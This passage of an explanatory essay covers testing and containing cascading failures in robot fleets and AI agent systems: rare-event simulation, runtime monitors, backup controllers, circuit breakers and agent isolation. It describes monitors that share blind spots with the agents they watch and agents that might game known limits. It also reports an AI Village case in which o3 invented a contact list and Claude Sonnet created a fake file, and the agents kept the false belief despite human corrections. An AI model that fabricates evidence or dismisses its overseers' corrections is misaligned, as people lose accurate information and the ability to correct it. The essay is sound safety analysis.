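Ordinary runs would have needed about two million simulated days to produce 100 cascades of this kind. The estimated rate depends on the two assumed probabilities. If crowding makes sensors fail more often, so that half of all failures happen during crowding, the true rate is 1 in 4,000. The estimate also leaves out every other way a cascade might start.

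Another method, called splitting, suits failures that grow gradually. Testers save the simulation whenever three robots have stopped, then restart it many times from those points with different random events. They do the same at six robots and at twelve. If one run in ten reaches each milestone from the previous one, and one in ten of those restarted at twelve brings down the fleet, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each of the four stages, testers would see about 100 collapses in 4,000 runs. Ordinary simulation would take about a million runs to produce as many. The detailed records of how those collapses developed are also useful for rehearsing investigations. Splitting helps little with a failure that jumps from one stopped robot to fifty, because there is no intermediate point to restart from.

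A search that finds a cascade gives engineers something to fix, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret. Its runs are not a random sample of normal days, so the 3/n rule does not apply, and it may have covered the wrong conditions.

### Monitors that act in time

Some failures will get through any test, so the fleet needs runtime monitors after release. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a report by authors from companies, universities and civil society, argues that the need for them depends on how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone can undo the action, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it.

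A delivery robot scores low on the first two factors on a lawn, where it can usually stop and try again, but high on both when crossing a road. The operator could therefore make the alarm more sensitive near roads. These factors describe one agent at a time, but in a cascade a robot with a routine job can matter a great deal if other agents depend on it. The operator could use its dependency map to add a fourth factor, the number of other agents each agent can disrupt.

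Partnership on AI recommends several layers of checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps. If three layers each caught 80 per cent of failures independently, together they would miss only 0.8 per cent. But if all three are unable to detect the same 10 per cent of failures, together they will miss at least that many. Shared blind spots are a risk with language models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may therefore approve that agent's mistakes.

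Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, according to Partnership on AI, and a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the current volume and complexity doesn't exist. Srikumar also co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two sources are not independent. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the frameworks now in use do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

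People need time to respond to a monitor's alerts. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when alerts exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors among the real alerts to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, since the tests with false claims in language-model teams showed that alarms achieve little if they don't block anything.

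### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a complex controller they can't fully verify. It adds a simple, verified controller as a backup and switches to it before the complex one can do anything irreversible. For example, a robot can use a learned policy to choose its routes, with a few lines of verified code as a backup to apply the brakes.

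The switch has to account for what the robot could do before the next check. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and checks its position every tenth of a second. Braking from its current speed takes 2 metres. But if the learned policy accelerates until the next check, as it might, the robot will travel 0.205 metres and then need 2.205 metres to brake. The switch must therefore take over if an obstacle is within 2.41 metres.

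Some of the best practical evidence comes from software on US Air Force F-16s that takes control from the pilot and climbs if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014, but the ground is easier to avoid than an obstacle that reacts.

A backup controller can start a cascade because other robots react to it. Suppose robot 6 follows robot 5 at the same speed, one metre behind, and robot 5's backup controller brakes to a halt. If robot 6 responds after a tenth of a second and brakes equally hard, it stops in time. If a heavy load cuts its braking to 0.6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 1.53 metres, so it hits robot 5. Each controller may be correct on its own, but the proof for robot 6 has to account for how hard robot 5 might brake.

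Safeguards can also contradict each other. In 2002, two planes collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Their onboard warning systems had told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller who didn't know this told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. A fleet with both onboard controllers and a control room needs a rule for which takes priority when they conflict.

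### Slowing agents down

Slowing agents down gives people and monitors more time to react. For automated markets, Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays between a decision and the resulting trade, and circuit breakers that slow or pause activity in steps. A five-second pause helped end the 2010 flash crash, which is evidence that such measures can work.

China's experience in January 2016 is evidence that circuit breakers can backfire. The country's new breaker paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Regulators suspended the breaker after it closed the market twice in four days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next threshold locked them in. Reid and colleagues want the triggers for limits on shared resources to be secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy might have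 helped in China too, but agents can't plan for a limit they don't know.

Delays in correcting speed can destabilise a line of vehicles. Under the simple stability condition for cruise control, a vehicle's time gap to the one ahead must be more than twice the time it takes to correct its speed. A robot that follows 1.2 seconds behind and corrects its speed within 0.5 seconds meets this condition. If a new safety rule slows its corrections to 0.7 seconds, it no longer does, and small slowdowns can grow along the line. Lowering the robots' top speed without slowing their corrections avoids this.

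### Isolating a suspect

An operator can also disconnect a suspect agent or send it home, but this can overload the rest. If 20 robots share work equally and each runs at 94 per cent of capacity, removing one raises the others to 99 per cent. If the operator removes the wrong robot first and then has to remove the right one too, the remaining 18 would need to run at 104 per cent. A tool that finds the right agent the first time therefore helps with containment as well as investigation.

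Isolation may also come too late. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the false belief from spreading.

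Removing o3 after the first day would have left the file in place, so an operator needs to be able to restore shared data to an earlier state as well as remove an agent. The operator also has to deal with any agents that the suspected agent started. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervising agent should also shut down its subordinates, so that orphaned programs don't keep running unnoticed. However, a false alarm about the supervisor would then stop its whole team.

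### Spare capacity and working offline

Spare capacity in shared services protects against many kinds of overload, even before anyone has diagnosed the cause. Companies often get it cheaply by pooling resources. If ten cities each have seven remote helpers for their cars, a single desk of 70 can send most of its staff wherever they are needed. But a surge in one city can then delay answers in the other nine, where cars were running normally. Reserving three helpers for each city would limit these delays but leave some staff idle. Spare capacity can also hide a problem, because staff who can easily handle 15 per cent more requests may not investigate why requests rose.

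Fallbacks that work without a network protect against an outage if they do more than stop the vehicle where it is, which is reportedly all Baidu's cars did in Wuhan. But they can cause trouble when every vehicle uses them at once. A hundred cars pulling over may fill the same few kerbs and block the lane beside them. Robots working offline also miss warnings, such as a message to stop using a bad map. When the network returns, each robot should wait a random time before reconnecting, so that the server isn't overloaded. If a hundred robots spread their first requests over a minute, the server gets fewer than two a second on average instead of a hundred at once.

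None of these measures lets one company stop another's agents. If two robotaxi fleets share a street, for example, each company can stop only its own cars. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

Every safeguard can do harm, so testers should run each fault-injection test with the safeguard on and again with it off. They should also trigger the safeguard when nothing is wrong, since false alarms may be more common than real emergencies.

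### Are these accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so failures spread before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that the two properties require opposite kinds of management, because people on the spot must be free to improvise when failures combine unexpectedly, while tight coupling requires fast, drilled responses under central control. More safeguards may not help, because they can fail too. In 1966, a piece of metal added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

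High-reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seem to escape this dilemma, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing. Crews train constantly and investigate near misses as warnings. The theorists' best evidence is that these organisations do dangerous work every day with few disasters. Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found so many close calls that he leaned towards Perrow's view.

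Operators of robot fleets have an advantage over aircraft carrier crews because they can rehearse the same disaster thousands of times. They can also loosen the coupling by widening the gaps between robots or putting fewer on each path. But a carrier's crew builds on decades of experience with equipment that changes slowly, while an update can change how every robot in a fleet behaves overnight. For fleets that change this often, Perrow's warning seems the safer guide. It favours spending on containment and keeping fleets smaller and more loosely coupled. The high-reliability view is also a reason to buy forensic tools, because an organisation can learn from a near miss only if it can work out what happened.

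### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and if automated cars are safer than human drivers, the delay allows road deaths that the cars would have prevented. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compared releasing cars that were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting for cars that were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, partly because cars improve through driving. In some futures, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

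The number of deaths caused by a short delay in deployment depends heavily on the size of the fleet. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a fleet drives 200 million miles a year with 80 per cent fewer deaths, it saves about two lives a year, so a three-month delay would lead to about 0.5 additional deaths. If automated cars did a tenth of all American driving, the same delay would lead to about 800. Delaying deployment to build forensic tools and test for cascades therefore does the least harm while fleets are small.

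Another argument for testing first is that a mass stoppage also causes delays, such as the suspension of about three months in Wuhan. If a test programme takes two weeks and a suspension lasts thirteen, the programme saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a suspension by more than about 15 percentage points. A small operator whose risk is already low may struggle to lower it that much, so it might do better to run the tests alongside a small pilot than to delay the whole deployment. The case for speed is weaker for warehouse robots and light shows, because waiting mostly costs money.
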